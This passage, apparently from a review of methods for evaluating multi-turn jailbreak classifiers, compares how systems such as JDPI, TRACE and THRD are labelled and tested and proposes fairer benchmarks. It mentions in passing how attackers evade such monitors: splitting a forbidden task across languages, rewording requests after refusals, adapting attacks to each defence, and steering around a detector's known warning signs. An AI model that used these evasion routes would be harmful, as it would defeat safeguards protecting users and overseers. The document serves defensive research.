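The history more than halved the false-positive rate. The drop in misses is small enough to be chance.

Scoring the accumulated messages has a real benefit, but some of the improvement probably comes from giving JDPI text that resembles its training data. Qiu and Li had trained it and set its threshold on complete prompts, each containing a whole request. The accumulated messages resemble such prompts, while a single message may be a fragment with a few words of cipher instructions. The improvement therefore does not necessarily show that JDPI can detect how messages relate to one another. A version trained on single messages would provide a fairer comparison.

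The researchers also tested a simple trained classifier that used the same embeddings. Its false-positive rate on complete prompts was only 10.7%, but it flagged every conversation, harmless or not, with either input. JDPI's false-positive rate rose too, from 11.0% on complete prompts to 22.0% when it could flag the accumulated messages at any point. Good results on complete texts evidently don't reliably predict how a classifier behaves on prefixes.

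Removing the history check from THRD had a much larger effect, but the change removed a whole prompt and its verdict, so it did not test one classifier with more or less context.

### What counts as a correct flag

Recall and precision also depend on what the labels mean. Suppose the assistant in the burglar alarm conversation gives harmless answers to the first three questions and refuses to write the checklist, and a classifier flags the conversation at turn 5, the question about the thief in a novel.

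| What the label describes | Label | The flag at turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply obtained by manipulation, as in the Zscaler data | Safe | False positive |
| The user's intention | Harmful | Correct |
| User and assistant separately, as in LLaVAShield | User unsafe, assistant safe | Correct for the user only |
| Risk at each user message, as in TRACE | Perhaps 1, 2, 3, 4 | Correct if 3 counts as a warning, otherwise two turns early |

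Test results can depend heavily on whether the labels describe the user's intention or the outcome of the conversation. Suppose a test contains 1,000 attacks, 400 of which the assistant refuses, and 1,000 harmless conversations. A classifier that flags every attack and nothing else is perfect if the labels describe intention. If they describe the outcome, its precision is 60% and its false-positive rate is 29%. A classifier that perfectly identifies harmful outcomes would have only 60% recall under the intention labels. Comparing two published recall figures is therefore nearly meaningless without comparing the labels.

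Some datasets give the same request different labels. BeaverTails, which Qiu and Li also used, labels each question and answer as a pair, so the same question can be safe with one answer and unsafe with another. These labels suit a classifier that checks replies, but one that must decide before the reply exists would have to guess which label applies.

#### The first warning turn

A label on a conversation's final outcome does not show when a live system should have acted. *TRACE* addresses this by turning a conversation with several user messages into several examples, each ending at a different user message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each example using only the text up to that point. This avoids some of the hindsight in STREAM's labels, which came from raters who knew the attacker's goal from the start.

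The rating scale also separates two questions that a yes-or-no label combines. A 3 means the conversation is heading somewhere harmful, but a normal answer to the latest message would still be harmless. A 4 means a normal answer would be harmful. An operator could steer the model at 3 and block at 4.

To check Claude's labels, Miah and colleagues had two trained graduate students rate 200 examples. They measured agreement with weighted kappa,

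κ = 1 - Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij

w_ij = (i - j)² / (n - 1)²

where O_ij is the share of examples that one rater scored i and the other j, E_ij is the share expected by chance, and n is the number of possible scores. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The students agreed with each other at 0.90 on the risk rating and with Claude at 0.86 and 0.84.

These figures are high, but the weighting gives little weight to disagreements on the hardest decisions. With five possible scores, a disagreement between 3 and 4 counts only a sixteenth as much as one between 1 and 5, even though the difference between 3 and 4 determines whether the assistant answers or refuses. Agreement on the action itself was 0.92 between the students, but only 0.82 and 0.81 between each student and Claude. The sample also included 75 harmless examples, many of them probably easy to score. Agreement on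 ambiguous conversations alone would better measure whether people can consistently identify a first warning turn.

### Tests that would be more convincing

A train-test split by source should reserve whole collections of both harmful and harmless conversations for testing. For synthetic conversations, the training data should also exclude the attack methods used in the test set and the models that wrote its text. Some existing tests meet these conditions in part. TRACE was tested on two attack methods that were not in its training data, while the Zscaler test mixed new material with conversations from collections used in training. LLaVAShield wrongly flagged many WildChat conversations, which shows why harmless collections should be held out too.

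Conversations matched for length need similar numbers of words as well as turns, because five long messages can reveal as much as ten short ones. A report could also include the AUROC of a rule that only counts turns, which takes very little computation. Ozmen and Majumdar's six-exchange comparison controls for the number of exchanges but includes only attacks.

Shuffling the earlier turns while leaving the newest message in place can show whether a classifier uses their order. Harmless conversations need to be shuffled too, since a classifier might react to the incoherence that shuffling creates. How to interpret the result depends on the harm. A classifier for escalation should use order, but one for task splitting may work well without it. Ma and colleagues tried shuffling with THRD, and the effect was too small to interpret.

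A related test would keep the final message identical and replace the earlier turns with harmless ones on the same subject. Any change in the score would have to come from the history. This test would work well with two Parloa calls that differ only in whether the log records a verification.

#### Real traffic

Testing on real conversations would solve the problem of artificial wording, but recall is hard to measure on them because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful. They can then be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of unflagged conversations are harmful. But if one conversation in 1,000 on the service is harmful, the classifier could still be missing nearly all the harmful ones.

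Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by reading many conversations that scored just below the threshold and fewer with very low scores, then weighting the results to match the traffic. They would still need some very low-scoring conversations, because these include any harmful ones that the classifier confidently missed. Anthropic's month-long trial of its production cascade measured refusals on real traffic, which is valuable evidence about false positives, but it did not measure recall.

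#### Users who adapt

A fixed set of attacks goes out of date once attackers can see what the system blocks. Fomin cites work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), who got past 12 recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The automated attackers used against THRD and TRACE adapt to some extent, since several reword a request after a refusal, but they were not designed to get past these particular defences. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew TRACE's 11 signs of manipulation could avoid them or try to manipulate the hidden assessment directly. Hu and colleagues leave robustness to adaptive attacks for future work.

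Anthropic's paid red-teaming comes closer to a convincing test, because participants could keep adapting their attacks to the complete system. But it covered only one family of harms, and a jailbreak bounty is a poor model of grooming, where the attacker is trying to influence a child.

#### Several languages

The tests of TRACE, Majhi's classifiers and Opus Moderation 2 used only English. A multilingual test should include more than translated English attacks, because translation may keep a template's structure but lose the slang and indirect phrasing of real users. It should also include conversations that change language partway through. Someone splitting a forbidden task could ask for one part in English and another in Hindi, and a classifier that works well in each language on its own might still fail to connect the two parts.
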